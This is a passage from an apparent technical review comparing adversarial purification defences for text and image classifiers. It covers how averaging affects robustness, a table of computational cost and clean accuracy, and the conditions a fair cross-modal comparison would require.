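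Averaging over more noised copies improved accuracy under attack for text but not for images. When one model refilled the text and another classified it, averaging ten refills instead of using one raised accuracy on attacked reviews by 52 points. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* averaged up to 40 runs of a diffusion purifier on images. This raised accuracy on clean images, by 8 points at the heavier noise level tested, but accuracy under attack stayed about the same.

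Part of the difference may come from when the attacks stop. A word-swap attack usually stops at the first wrong answer, even one that occurs by chance, whereas PGD runs for a fixed number of steps. Some of the 52-point gain on reviews may therefore reflect how the test counts successes, though the gain is still real for a defender whose attackers need only one wrong answer.

### What the defences cost

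The table shows how much work each defence does per input, and the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs without and with the defence. The text figures are for AG News and the image figures are for CIFAR-10. DiffuseDef's figures include adversarial training.

| Defence | Model runs per input | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blank-filling (Li and colleagues) | 10 refills, 10 classifications | 92.0% → 90.6% |
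| DiffuseDef | 1 encoding, 50 runs of a small denoiser | 94.4% → 94.8% |
| ATINTER | 1 rewrite, 1 classification | 94.9% → 94.7% |
| Three GPT-4o versions | 3 rewrites, 3 classifications | 94.6% → 92.4% |
| DiffPure | 100 denoising steps, 1 classification | 96.1% → 89.0% |

The runs differ greatly in computation, since one rewrite by GPT-4o takes far more than one pass through BERT. Even so, text purifiers have not lost more accuracy on clean inputs than DiffPure. News items contain more words that reveal their topic than are needed to classify them, and a model that fills in masked words returns most words unchanged.

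The eight-pass image purifier needs much more computation. On CIFAR-10 it averages ten runs of 470 denoising steps each, or 4,700 steps per picture, and its clean accuracy is about the same as DiffPure's. Nguyen and colleagues found that it took 47 seconds to purify one ImageNet picture, compared with about one second for NADD. Dai and colleagues claim that their purifier, which needs no gradient calculations, is on average 44 times as fast as existing diffusion purifiers.

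Defences that take a lot of computation to run also take a lot to test. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to attack 1,024 ImageNet pictures, or about 79 minutes of processor time per picture. For text, an ordinary search with 357 queries to the purifier of Li and colleagues would take about 7,100 model runs per news item, and the patient search, with 54 times as many queries, would take about 390,000. With three GPT-4o rewrites per query, even the ordinary search would need more than 1,000 calls to GPT-4o per item. The computation required may be one reason researchers have tested rewriters on attacks made beforehand.

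### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of text and image purifiers would first have to give both attackers the same knowledge of the defence and let both search until further effort no longer helps. The current image figures come from a white-box attack on DiffPure that uses thousands of random draws per image, while the text figures come from word-substitution programs that usually query the model once per candidate.

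The permitted changes would also have to be equally noticeable in images and text. People can barely perceive the image changes, but they often notice word swaps. The tester could limit the changes so that people detect them equally often in both media and still give the original answer. These limits might weaken text attacks so much that undefended classifiers do quite well, and text would then look less vulnerable than images before any purification.

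The image and text tasks should have the same number of categories, similar clean accuracy and similar amounts of redundant evidence. Classifying smiles and classifying eyeglasses gave very different results on the same photographs, as did classifying topics and sentiment in text, so one image dataset and one text dataset wouldn't be enough. Both defences should also have the same computing budget, lose the same amount of clean accuracy, and be tested under the same rule on repeated submissions.

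Two studies partly compare text with images. Alotaibi and Ahmed apply five common criteria, including success rate and number of queries, to attacks on text models, image models and models that handle both, but they take the figures from separate papers with different systems and limits. Chen and colleagues use the same method to derive guarantees for masked text and for images with Gaussian noise. Those guarantees are directly comparable, but they depend only on the noise and on how often the model is right, so they can't measure how well a purifier rebuilds what the noise has damaged.
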